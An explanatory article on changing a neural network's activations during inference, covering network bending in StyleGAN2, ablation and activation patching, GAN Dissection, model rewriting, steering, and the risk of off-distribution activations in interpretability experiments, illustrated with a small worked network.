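# Changing a neural network's computation while it runs, for interpretability and for art

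## What it means to change a network's computation while it runs

Network bending, ablation, activation patching and activation steering are ways of changing the numbers a trained neural network computes while it is producing an output. They leave the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these methods to find out what a given part of a model contributes. Artists use them to make images, video and sound that prompting does not produce.

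Artists and interpretability researchers use different terms for these changes. Artists call it network bending, or model bending, when they insert transformations into a trained generative model as it runs. Interpretability researchers call it ablation when they remove a component's contribution, activation patching when they copy a value from one run of a model into another, and activation steering when they add a chosen direction to a language model's internal values. All of these changes happen during inference, which means running a finished model rather than training it. Any deliberate change of this kind, whose effect is then observed in the output, is called an intervention.

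### A network small enough to do by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds further learned constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with one input x, two units in the middle (the "hidden" units) and one output:

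h1 = ReLU(2x − 1)

h2 = ReLU(−x + 3)

output = 3h1 + h2

For x = 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 2 and the output is 5. The weights (2, −1, 3 and 1) and the biases (−1 and 3) stay the same for every input. The values h1 and h2 are activations, which change with the input. In the convolutional networks behind many image generators, each feature of a layer produces a two-dimensional grid of activations, called an activation map, which one can view as a small greyscale picture.

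The chain of operations from x to the output is the network's computational graph. *Expanding the Generative Space* (Broad, 2024), a doctoral thesis on making generative networks diverge from their training data, defines the graph as including the input data, the learned parameters, the layout of the network and the functions it applies. One can insert another operation between the step that computes h1 and the step that uses it.

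Broad, Berns and colleagues (2021), in *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning*, wrote this down for a network of two layers. Unaltered, the network computes σ(W2 σ(W1 x + b1) + b2), where W1 and W2 hold the weights, b1 and b2 the biases, and σ is the non-linear function. With an insert it computes

u = σ(W2 f(σ(W1 x + b1), y) + b2)

Here f is the inserted transformation and y is its setting, which the user controls. In the small network, W1 has entries 2 and −1, b1 has entries −1 and 3, W2 has entries 3 and 1, and b2 is zero. (The outer σ can also be ReLU, since the sum is never negative here.) If f sets h2 to zero, the output at x = 1 drops from 5 to 3. If f multiplies h1 by 5, the output rises to 17. In an image generator, f might rotate or enlarge an activation map, as Broad did with StyleGAN2.

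Even in a network this small, the result of an ablation holds only for the input that produced it. Removing h2 changes the output by 2 at x = 1 and by 1 at x = 2, but has no effect at x = 4, because h2 is already zero there. Someone who tested only x = 4 would conclude that h2 never affects the output.

### Prompting, fine-tuning, weight editing and intervention

There are more familiar ways to get a different output. A user can change the input, for example by writing a new prompt. In the example network, setting x = 2 gives h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and an output of 10. An engineer can also fine-tune the network, which means training it further, usually on new examples. If that changes the weight from 3 to 4, the output at x = 1 becomes 6. Weight editing also changes the weights, but it avoids a full round of training by overwriting chosen weights directly or with a short, targeted optimisation.

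| Method | What changes in the example | How long the change lasts | Which outputs it affects | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input: x = 2 gives 10 | One request | The answer to that request | Permission to send inputs; one run |
| Fine-tuning | A weight, through more training: 3 to 4 gives 6 | Until someone restores the old weights | Every output that depends on the changed weights | Weights one can train; usually example data; many runs with gradients |
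| Weight editing | A weight, set directly: 3 to 4 gives 6 | Until someone restores the old weights | Every output that depends on the changed weights | Weights one can overwrite; few examples or none; usually little computation |
| Inference-time intervention | An activation: 3 without h2, 17 with h1 times 5 | As long as the insert stays in place | Only the runs, steps or positions the user picks | Access to the running computation; often no data; roughly one ordinary run |

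Weight editing needs little data and has wide effects. Broad and colleagues describe a method by David Bau and others in which a user alters one generated picture in an image editor, say by removing a watermark. The method then freezes every layer but one, and an optimiser adjusts that layer until the network produces the altered picture. Afterwards the change appears in all the pictures the model generates.

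Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025) point out in *Explainability-in-Action*, which presents a bending tool for image models, that an intervention can be as narrow as its user likes and that a fixed one, such as a rotation, requires no training or data. Applying a transformation takes almost no computation, but finding which of several hundred features in a layer is worth transforming can take a good deal, and a steering direction is usually derived from example data.

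The larger difference from prompting is that changing activations directly can produce hidden states that no input produces. In the small network, h2 = 2 happens only at x = 1, where h1 is 1, so no input gives h1 = 5 together with h2 = 2. Multiplying h1 by 5 gives exactly that pair. The input x = 10/3 also produces the resulting output, 17, but with h2 = 0. Artists who find the prompt box confining want hidden states that prompts can't produce.

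### How firm is the line between activations and weights?

The distinction between intervening on a running network and editing its weights is less firm than the table suggests, because some interventions and edits can't be distinguished by their outputs. Multiplying h1 by 5 and then by its output weight of 3 is the same as multiplying it by 15, so a network with an output weight of 15 for h1 matches the altered network at every input. At x = 2, for example, both give 46. Likewise, removing h2 is the same as changing its output weight from 1 to 0.

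Changing the weights cannot reproduce a threshold. Let f replace h1 with 1 if it is at least 0.5 and with 0 otherwise. At x = 1 the output stays 5. At x = 2, h1 falls from 3 to 1 and the output from 10 to 4. Changing only the output weight on h1 fails because the weight would have to be 3 to match the first output and 1 to match the second. Changing the other weights as well does not help, because the output of the thresholded network jumps from 2.25 to 5.25 as x passes 0.75, and a sum of ReLUs with finite weights never jumps. Writing the threshold into the architecture and calling the result a new model would only change how we describe the computation.

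*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this overlap precise for language models by putting fine-tuning of selected weights, LoRA and steering into one formula. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two small matrices to a large one. All three methods change a layer's weights or biases by some amount times a strength setting, and steering changes only the bias. In the small network, adding 2 to h1 raises the output by 6 for every x, as an output bias of 6 would. The methods differ in how many values must be stored. By the paper's formulas, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million values for the full update, 65,536 for LoRA at rank 8, and 4,096 for a steering vector.

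A constant shift to an activation cannot reproduce every weight change. Changing the weight from 3 to 4 adds 1 to the output at x = 1, and so does adding a third to h1. At x = 2, the weight change adds 3, but the shift still adds 1. To match the weight change at every input, the shift must grow with h1. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) train shifts that can vary in this way. They compared small changes to activations with small changes to weights inside the feed-forward part of a transformer block (one of the repeated units in the architecture of today's language models). The two agree to first order except for one term, which comes from the last weight matrix of the feed-forward part. An intervention can supply this term if it is placed after the feed-forward part, but not if it is placed before.

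Their trained interventions, placed at the end of each block, came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04 percent of the parameters. They also found that each method can express functions that the other cannot. A block adds its own result, F(x), to its incoming value x. Fine-tuning the weights that compute F changes F(x) but not x, while a shift after the addition acts on their sum. Training both at once beat either alone by up to 3.8 percent.

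Other methods are borderline cases. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors, which are added at run time, into edits to the weights of individual attention heads and neurons. In *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending*, Aldegheri, Rogalska and colleagues (2023) inserted a small module between the layers of an image generator and briefly trained only that module towards a new goal, leaving the original weights unchanged. Some neural synthesizers let a player alter the weights in real time.

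So the boundary is partly a matter of convenience, but the convenience is considerable. An experimenter can try a hundred values of the setting y, apply the insert to one step of a longer process, and remove it afterward without keeping a second copy of the model.

### Hooks, replaced modules and wrapped layers

Most of this work uses PyTorch, a programming library in which a network consists of nested pieces of code called modules. The simplest way to change a network's computation is with a hook, a function that the user attaches to a module. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook runs each time the module has computed its output, and any value the hook returns replaces that output. That page covers a hook for all modules at once, which PyTorch recommends only for debugging and profiling, but a user can also attach a hook to a single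 module. Attaching a hook returns a handle, and the user can remove the hook by calling the handle's remove function. To ablate h2 in the small network, a user only needs a hook on the first layer that receives (1, 2) and returns (1, 0).

A second technique replaces the module's code. *Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2026) describes a plugin for Wan, an open video generator. When the plugin starts, it replaces three classes of module in the model with altered versions that read the user's slider settings every time they run. Moving a slider therefore changes the video while it plays, at about 15 frames per second on a single graphics card.

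The third technique wraps every module in advance so that the user can access all inputs and outputs. NNsight, an open-source library that extends PyTorch, does this. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last word inverts the meaning of the model's continuation, for example from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes six lines of code with ordinary hooks and three with NNsight.

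NNsight stores such an experiment as an intervention graph, a small second computational graph connected to the model's own. Some connections read a value from the model and others write a value back. The combined graph may not contain a loop. An experimenter can therefore use h1 to change the output stage, but cannot use the output to change h1 in the same run, because the output depends on h1.

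### Who can get at the activations

Every technique above requires the user's code to run partway through the model's computation, which commercial services do not normally allow. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, describes the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini services as black boxes because customers can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or alter the steps between. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to companies' secrecy about their model parameters.

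Open weights remove that obstacle, but researchers still need the hardware. Running a language model of 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over several machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns 25 percent. They suspect engineering difficulties were as much a cause as a lack of models, because better open models existed by then. Their count ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover what researchers have used since.

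NDIF, their answer to the hardware problem, keeps large open models loaded on shared machines, accepts intervention graphs from many users, and runs each one inside the model's computation. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell among the available models. *NAIRR at 2 years*, from the US National Science Foundation, which funds the project, places it at Northeastern University. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* explains that researchers can modify how a hosted model runs without taking custody of it. In principle, a company could offer the same kind of access to a closed model, so the owner's choice of interface is what rules out interventions on commercial systems.

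### Circuit bending and the artists' routes

Broad took the name "network bending" from circuit bending, a practice in electronic music, after first planning to call the paper "hacking the computational graph". Abuzuraiq and Pasquier recount that circuit benders open up cheap devices such as toys and synthesizers and short-circuit or rewire them to make sounds their manufacturers never planned. Cole and Grierson (2026), in *AttentionBender*, associate circuit bending with Reed Ghazala, and place network bending in the same lineage as Ghazala's work, Nam June Paik's modified hardware and Stan Brakhage's interventions on film. The idea for network bending came from a conversation between Broad and Mick Grierson, then Broad's supervisor, who wanted to "stick my hand in the model and squeeze it". Two other developers, Pinkney and Pouliot, independently arrived at similar techniques around the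 same time.

Squeezing the model mid-run is only one of the things an artist can do to it. Broad (2024), in *Using Generative AI as an Artistic Material*, sorts artists' interventions by the part of the system they disturb:

- **Inputs.** For *Introspections*, Philipp Schmitt gave blank pictures to models built to turn photographs into line drawings and back. The first results were blank too. After Schmitt had fed the results back in many times, detailed artefacts appeared.
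- **Training.** For *(un)stable equilibrium*, Broad removed the training data altogether and had two generators learn to imitate each other.
- **Weights.** For *Neural Glitch*, Mario Klingemann randomly altered, deleted or exchanged the weights of trained networks.
- **The computational graph.** This is the route of network bending.

In terms of the small network, Schmitt chose an unusual input x, Broad changed the training procedure that produces the weight 3, Klingemann overwrote that weight, and network bending inserts a function f after h1.

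What these artists have in common is a wish to get away from the training data, and computational-creativity researchers call that active divergence. Broad and colleagues define it statistically. A training set follows some distribution P, and ordinary training produces a model whose outputs follow an approximation, P′, as close to P as it can get. Active divergence aims on purpose at a new distribution U, which approximates neither P nor any other known body of data. (The closeness of two distributions is a separate matter from "divergent thinking" in psychology.)

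Their survey sorts the methods into eight families. Two change how a model is trained, either by using the dataset as inspiration instead of a target or by using no data at all. Three others take a trained model and search it for outputs that the data never contained, fine-tune it away from its data, or feed its outputs into further models. Network blending mixes the weights or predictions of several models. Model rewriting, which includes *Neural Glitch*, changes the weights or layout of one model. Network bending works on a single trained model without using data or changing the weights.

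The taxonomy's families classify methods by procedure, and different procedures can produce the same output. Multiplying a feature by 5 is network bending and multiplying its outgoing weights by 5 is model rewriting, but the pictures would be identical. Thresholding the feature, however, has an effect that rewriting the existing weights cannot copy. The taxonomy is useful for identifying what an artist did but is a poor guide to how much the outputs changed, and the researchers who proposed it were still asking for ways to measure that in 2021.

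### Values that the later layers never met

Suppose that training used only inputs between 0 and 2, so the output stage received only values of h1 between 0 and 3 and of h2 between 1 and 3. Multiplying h1 by 5 at x = 1 changes its value to 5, and removing h2 changes its value to 0. Both new values are outside the training ranges, which makes them off-distribution activations. The later layers never received such values in training, so their response may not reflect how the network normally works.

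Values can also be off-distribution in combination even when each is ordinary on its own. If we copy h1 = 3 from the run at x = 2 into the run at x = 1, where h2 = 2, both values are within range, but no input produces them together. The output is 11, higher than any the network gives for inputs between 0 and 2. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that repeatedly swapping single coordinates between natural activations will produce some results outside the natural region, unless that region happens to be a box aligned with the axes. They then tested three popular intervention methods on real models and found such departures with all three.

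Changing a network's activations while it runs can push them outside the region that training established. An artist seeking active divergence may welcome this. However, Xu and colleagues found that steering a language model more strongly towards a chosen concept also makes its answers less coherent and less relevant to the task, and they attribute most of that loss to activations leaving this region.

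The problem is harder to notice when the goal is to explain a model, because the output can look sensible. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is dormant on natural inputs. Adding a unit that computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − 4) gives the small network such a pathway. For inputs from 0 to 2, h1 + h2 never exceeds 4, so the unit stays at zero. The copying experiment raises the sum to 5, so the unit outputs 1. If that pushed the network's output towards the answer the experimenter expected, the experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses.

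In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately created interventions that worked for the wrong reason. They planted dormant units in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and ran about 1.4 million interventions. By switching the planted units off, they could tell which successful interventions depended on those units. The obvious check, measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones, did badly. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The interventions that worked for the wrong reason tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others.

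Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream, which forced later units back into the ranges they occupy in natural runs and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or more when the planted pathway drove individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, as with the 3 and the 2 above, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and a refined version made up only part of the difference.

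Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range. This figure doesn't count unnatural combinations of units that were each within range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen deliberately barred a search from using the model's main directions. The search still succeeded on a grammar task, and about 30 percent of its successes depended on activity outside the natural range.

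## GAN Dissection: removing and inserting units in an image generator

Early interventions on image generators used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which were the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN has two networks, trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives both generated pictures and photographs and estimates which are generated. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to reduce its mistakes and the generator's weights to increase them. After training, the generator works alone, and each new list of random numbers gives a new picture.

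This kind of training doesn't require labeled photographs. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues asked whether a generator still ends up with units that correspond to trees or doors, and whether those units cause the trees and doors in its pictures. A unit here is one feature of a convolutional layer, with its own activation map. They studied three versions of Progressive GAN, trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene, such as church exteriors, kitchens and bedrooms.

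*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a 2020 follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, gives the model's dimensions. The model turns a list of 512 random numbers into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, using 15 convolutional layers. Most of the interventions take place in the fourth layer, which has 512 units, each with an 8 by 8 activation map. Each cell of a map therefore corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the picture.

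### Matching units to objects

The first step, dissection, labels the units. It uses a segmentation model, a separate network that marks which pixels of a picture belong to a tree, a door or any of several hundred other things. For each unit, the method enlarges the activation map to the size of the picture and keeps only the area where the activation exceeds a threshold. It then compares this area with the area the segmentation model marks as, say, tree. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the unit's area is 40 pixels, the tree's is 50 and they share 30, the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5.

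Real scores were lower. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different colours and materials, seen from different viewpoints, with an IoU of 0.34. Bau and colleagues accepted an IoU as low as 0.05 as a match if the unit also classified at least three quarters of the pixels correctly. Almost no units in the first layer matched an object, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and units from layer 10 onward mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

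A good match does not show that a unit produces the object. In the 2020 study, one unit of a kitchen generator predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator also drew large windows when that unit was inactive.

### Switching sets of units off and on

The second step tests for causes. Ablation sets a group of units to zero at chosen locations, while insertion sets them to a constant, the average value they have where the object is present. The segmentation model then measures how much of the object each altered picture contains. Bau and colleagues define the average causal effect of a set of units U on an object c as

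δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on and x_off are the pictures with the units forced on and off, s marks the pixels belonging to c, and E is an average over pictures and locations. GAN Dissection divides s by the object's usual share of the picture so that rare and common objects are comparable. If trees cover 30 percent of the tested area with the units on, 5 percent with them off and 10 percent normally, the effect is 2.5.

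There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test. Instead, the method gives every unit a degree of intervention between 0 and 1 and adjusts all 512 degrees together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that keeps them small. It then uses the 20 units with the highest degrees for that object in every picture.

In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are harder to remove when the training scenes nearly always contain them, as conference rooms do chairs. Another plausible explanation is that some objects are represented by more units than the ablation removed. The dining-room generator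 had 31 units in one layer that matched tables or parts of tables, so ablating only 20 could leave enough to still produce a table.

Trees were an intermediate case. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the units of a church generator by their IoU with trees and removed the top 20. Tree pixels fell by 53.3 percent over 10,000 pictures, while the buildings stayed the same. Walls and windows appeared where trees had stood. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the generator computes parts of a building that are hidden in the finished picture. But the later layers could also have filled the gap based on the surrounding wall, and the pictures alone are not enough to tell which happened.

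The effect of inserting units depended heavily on location. Forcing the same 20 door units on at one cell of the map could add a door whose size, style and orientation suited the building. This worked best where there was already a window, and sometimes it only enlarged an existing door. It almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree.

The 2018 paper offers some evidence that the generator has a rule about where doors belong. When the researchers traced the change through the later layers, it grew until layer 12 and affected the final layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. But door activations surrounded by sky are probably off-distribution, so a weak response to them need not reflect a rule about doors. The paper did not establish how the later layers suppress the signal.

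### Removing units that spoil the picture

The most practical result came from removing units linked to visible flaws in the generated images. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each unit in the fourth layer, picked out 20 units associated with flaws in about ten minutes, and set those units to zero.

GAN Dissection measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones; lower is better. Ablating the 20 units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for the random ablation. The FID figures come from 10,000 pictures chosen because they strongly activated the faulty units, so they measure the improvement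 on bad pictures rather than on average. An automatic search, which ranked units by the FID of the pictures that activated them most, found 10 of the 20 hand-picked units.

### GANPaint

GANPaint turned these interventions into a drawing program. A user picks a concept such as "door" or "dome" and paints over part of a picture. In that area, the program forces the concept's 20 units on, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing, and the generator redraws the scene.

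Editing a user's own photograph is harder, because the program must first find activations from which the generator reproduces it. In *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020) found that this worked almost perfectly for pictures the generator had made but poorly for many real photographs, where a generator of church images left out people and vehicles.

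To fix this, they kept the early layers, which determine the objects and layout, and multiplied the later layers' activations by 1 + δ, where δ is a small correction that an optimiser fits to the unedited parts of the photograph. This took just under 30 seconds per edit. Adjusting the later layers' weights instead made the generator oversensitive and produced artefacts, and raters preferred the weight-adjusted version in only 33.1 percent of paired comparisons. The new method did only slightly better than Laplacian pyramid blending, an established way of merging two pictures, which 47.2 percent preferred. Some edits also failed. For example, erasing chairs could leave shapes like chair legs behind.

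### Rewriting a rule for every picture

According to MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, the way doors would not appear in the sky reminded David Bau of an "if" statement in a program, and he looked for its equivalent in the network's layers. This led to model rewriting, the weight-editing method mentioned earlier that can remove watermarks from everything a model generates. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues treat a layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key k is the vector of activations at one location, and the layer's weight matrix W turns it into a value v = Wk, a small pattern of activations for the next layer. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys, so changing the value for that key should change tower tops everywhere.

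For a purely linear layer, the change that gives a chosen key k* a new value while disturbing the others least is

W1 = W0 + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The matrix C records how the keys vary together, and the vector Λ depends on the new value. If there are only two keys, (1, 0) for tower tops and (0, 1) for doors, and C is the identity matrix, the update changes only the first column of W, so tower tops change and doors do not. Real keys overlap, and C⁻¹ adjusts the direction of the change to reduce the effect on other keys. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the method keeps this direction and finds Λ by optimisation.

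A user specifies the rule by copying an object from one picture, pasting it into another and marking a few similar places where it should apply. After the user pastes a rider's hat onto a horse's head, the model draws hats on its other horses too. In a church model, replacing domes with spires changed 92 percent of dome pixels as intended, while fine-tuning all the weights changed 41 percent. Replacing domes with trees changed only 49 percent as intended.

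The same paper compared rewriting directly with GAN Dissection on a StyleGAN2 church model that had picked up watermarks from its training photographs. These are the numbers of visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

| Change to the model | Middle of the picture | Bottom of the picture |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rewriting one layer | 0 | 0 |

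Setting 60 units to zero also began to distort the churches. A small change in the right direction across a layer's weights was more precise than removing whole units, which suggests that the watermark did not correspond to any convenient set of units. Rewriting one layer's weights also reversed a kitchen model's link between windows and reflections, so that adding a window dimmed the tabletop. A change to one layer can therefore override the relationship, but this doesn't show that the relationship was originally stored there. MIT News reported that some other rules were hard to edit.

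### Swapping groups of units without labels

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) found groups of units without a segmentation model. They generated two pictures from different random inputs, then generated the first again with one unit's activation map copied from the second. Averaging the absolute change at each pixel over many such pairs gave an influence map for the unit. They then grouped units whose influence maps covered similar areas and swapped whole groups at once.

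In a face generator, three groups of units corresponded roughly to the face, the hair and the background. Swapping the face group put one person's features under another's hair without a visible seam. The researchers chose the number of groups by hand, but three was a sensible choice. When they repeated the grouping on partly different sets of units, more than 90 percent of the assignments agreed, and agreement dropped considerably with four groups. They tried the method on four kinds of generator. In BigGAN, which generates images of many kinds of object, swaps between classes produced a teddy bear in a tree and an animal with a teddy's texture and a koala's colour.

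Copied values are safer than zeros or constants because the network computed them, but they can still form combinations that the network would not normally produce. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if it yields only pictures that the original model could have produced. A swap is sure to be faithful if every natural state of the group can occur with every natural state of the remaining units. This condition extends the box-shaped region in the proof by Grant and colleagues to groups of units. An artist might prefer unfaithful swaps, which Besserve and colleagues saw as a way to put objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

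### What the labeller misses, and what came next

GAN Dissection can label a unit only with a concept that its segmentation model recognises. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, and people agreed on a word for 201 of them. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those, and raters accepted 149 of its labels. One of the 47 units it missed responded to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, for which the segmentation model had no label.

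The segmentation model also measures the causal effect, so its mistakes affect both steps. It made more mistakes on unrealistic pictures, which interventions can produce. The range of interventions was also narrow. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) argue that other transformations reveal functions that ablation misses.

Image generation has since moved to diffusion models, partly because their training is more stable and so easier to scale. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, including Bau, 2024) analyses these models by switching features on and off. It finds the features with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a few learned directions. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders for this purpose. The definition of a unit has widened accordingly. *Evaluating Neuron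 Explanations* (2025) counts any single number computed from the input as a unit, including the activation along a direction through many neurons.

Researchers still study individual neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses up to 50,000 generated pictures, without a list of objects, to match neurons in a diffusion model with neurons in an image-recognition model. For recognition models, *LINE* (2026) replaces the fixed list with labels proposed by a language model. It checks some of these labels by editing the input. When an image model erased the volcano from a photograph, the activation of the "volcano" neuron fell almost to zero. LINE can miss a concept that its image generator fails to draw.

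## Network bending in StyleGAN2: transforming activation maps

GAN Dissection let an experimenter turn a group of units off or on. Network bending software by Terence Broad, Frederic Fol Leymarie and Mick Grierson can rotate, shift, shrink, thicken or multiply the activation maps in any layer of a trained generator. They posted the first version of their paper in May 2020 and revised it in 2021.

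Broad had already made generators diverge from their training data by training them in unusual ways. Those methods were hard to control, and by Broad's account they made the generators' output less varied. In 2019 Broad began writing simple transformations directly into the code of the first StyleGAN, an image generator from NVIDIA. Justin Pinkney, who arrived at the technique independently, added filters to a version of StyleGAN written in MATLAB. The software index Ecosyste.ms says Pinkney's project was created in October 2019 and last changed in June 2020, so it's unclear from the dates who had filters running first.

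### The maps inside StyleGAN2

The published experiments use StyleGAN2, the leading generator of photorealistic pictures at the time. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) describes it as two networks in a row. The first turns a list of random numbers into another list, called w. The second network starts from a 4 by 4 grid of learned numbers with 512 features, which is the same for every picture, and enlarges it in stages, with two layers at each resolution. The list w makes the pictures differ by setting a factor for each feature at every layer. This factor, called a style parameter, makes the feature count for more or less.

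Broad and colleagues could bend 16 layers in the model of human faces. Layers 1 and 2 each have 512 maps of 8 by 8 cells, and layers 15 and 16 each have 32 maps of 1,024 by 1,024. Together, the 16 layers have 5,056 maps for a single picture. They also bent models of churches and cats, which produce smaller pictures and have 12 layers.

### Ten transformations

Broad and colleagues treat each map as a greyscale picture with values from −1 to 1, transform it, and pass the result to the next layer. They list ten kinds of transformation. In the table, x is the value of a cell, and (a, b) is its position measured from the centre of the map.

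| Transformation | Formula | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x becomes 0 | Erases it |
| Inversion | x becomes 1 − x | Swaps high and low values |
| Scalar multiplication | x becomes p·x | Strengthens or weakens it; a negative p also flips the sign |
| Binary threshold | x becomes 1 if x ≥ t, otherwise 0 | Leaves only two values |
| Reflection | (a, b) moves to (−a, b) or (a, −b) | Mirrors it |
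| Translation | (a, b) moves to (a + p₁, b + p₂) | Shifts it |
| Scaling | (a, b) moves to (k₁a, k₂b) | Enlarges or shrinks it |
| Rotation | (a, b) moves to (a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ) | Turns it by the angle θ |
| Erosion | x becomes the smallest value within r cells | Thins bright areas |
| Dilation | x becomes the largest value within r cells | Thickens bright areas |

Inversion replaces each activation x with 1 − x, so a feature that was inactive everywhere, with a map full of zeros, gets a map full of ones. Inverting a layer therefore switches on features that had no part in the picture. The operation is not quite a photographic negative, because on a scale from −1 to 1 the negative of x would be −x, whereas 1 − x runs from 0 to 2.

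Dilation grows the bright patches in an activation map, and erosion shrinks them. With a radius of one cell, dilation turns the row 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 into 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0. Erosion turns the same row into 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0, removing the single bright cell and shrinking the patch of three to one.

A user can list any number of transformations in a short text file, specifying the layer, strength, and features for each. The features can be all those in the layer, a random percentage of them, or one of the ready-made groups described below. One of Broad's examples inverts all of layer 2, thresholds a random half of layer 6, and multiplies one group in layer 6 by 5. Because the random half changes on every run, the same file produces a different picture each time.

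### Why the layer matters

Broad and colleagues rotated every map in one layer of the face model by 45 degrees, and the resulting picture depended heavily on which layer they chose. In layer 1, each cell covers a square of 128 by 128 pixels, so the rotation tilts the rough layout of the face. Fifteen more layers then add detail to the tilted layout, using weights trained on upright faces. In layer 15, the maps have the same resolution as the picture and only one layer follows, so the result should be close to rotating the finished picture in an image editor. It would not be identical, because StyleGAN2 converts its maps into colour at every resolution and adds the results together, and the colour from the lower resolutions stays upright.

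The roles of the intermediate layers are roughly known. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) cites earlier work on StyleGAN in which early layers controlled the layout, middle layers the presence of objects, and late layers the final rendering.

Let f be everything the network does after the insert, and let r be the rotation. If f(r(X)) equals r(f(X)) for every set of maps X, then rotating early and rotating late give the same picture, and f is called equivariant to rotation. Ordinary convolutions are not equivariant to rotation. For example, suppose a layer subtracts from each cell the value of its left-hand neighbour, and its input is a horizontal bar three cells long, with value 1 on a background of 0. The output has two non-zero cells, a 1 at the start of the bar and a −1 just past its end. If the bar is turned upright first, the output has six non-zero cells, because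 the layer detects vertical edges and the bar's long sides are now vertical. A face generator has thousands of detectors like this, and a rotation in layer 1 passes through far more of them than a rotation in layer 15.

### Sorting thousands of features into groups

Nobody can work through 5,056 maps by hand, and in Broad's first experiments changing a single feature usually did nothing recognisable. Changing random subsets was more promising. About one picture in every 50 to 100 kept or changed something identifiable that the rest did not, such as an intact pair of eyes or a mouth. Broad suspected that particular sets of features were responsible and looked for a way to find them without labelled pictures. The method groups features by where in the picture they tend to be active:

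1. Generate 1,000 pictures and save the activation map of every feature in every layer.
2. For each layer, train a small convolutional network to look at one map and name the feature that produced it. In layer 3, that means choosing among 512 answers.
3. Force this classifier to squeeze each map into ten numbers before it answers.
4. Throw the answers away and keep the ten numbers. Average them over the 1,000 pictures, so that every feature has one list of ten.
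5. Sort the features of each layer into groups with k-means, a standard method that places a few centres among the lists, assigns each list to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.

The classifier is useful only because step 3 compresses each map to ten numbers. Ten numbers are too few to keep 512 features neatly apart, so maps that look alike end up with similar numbers. Broad and colleagues expected this to reduce the classifier's accuracy and wanted it to, since when the classifier confuses two features, their maps are alike.

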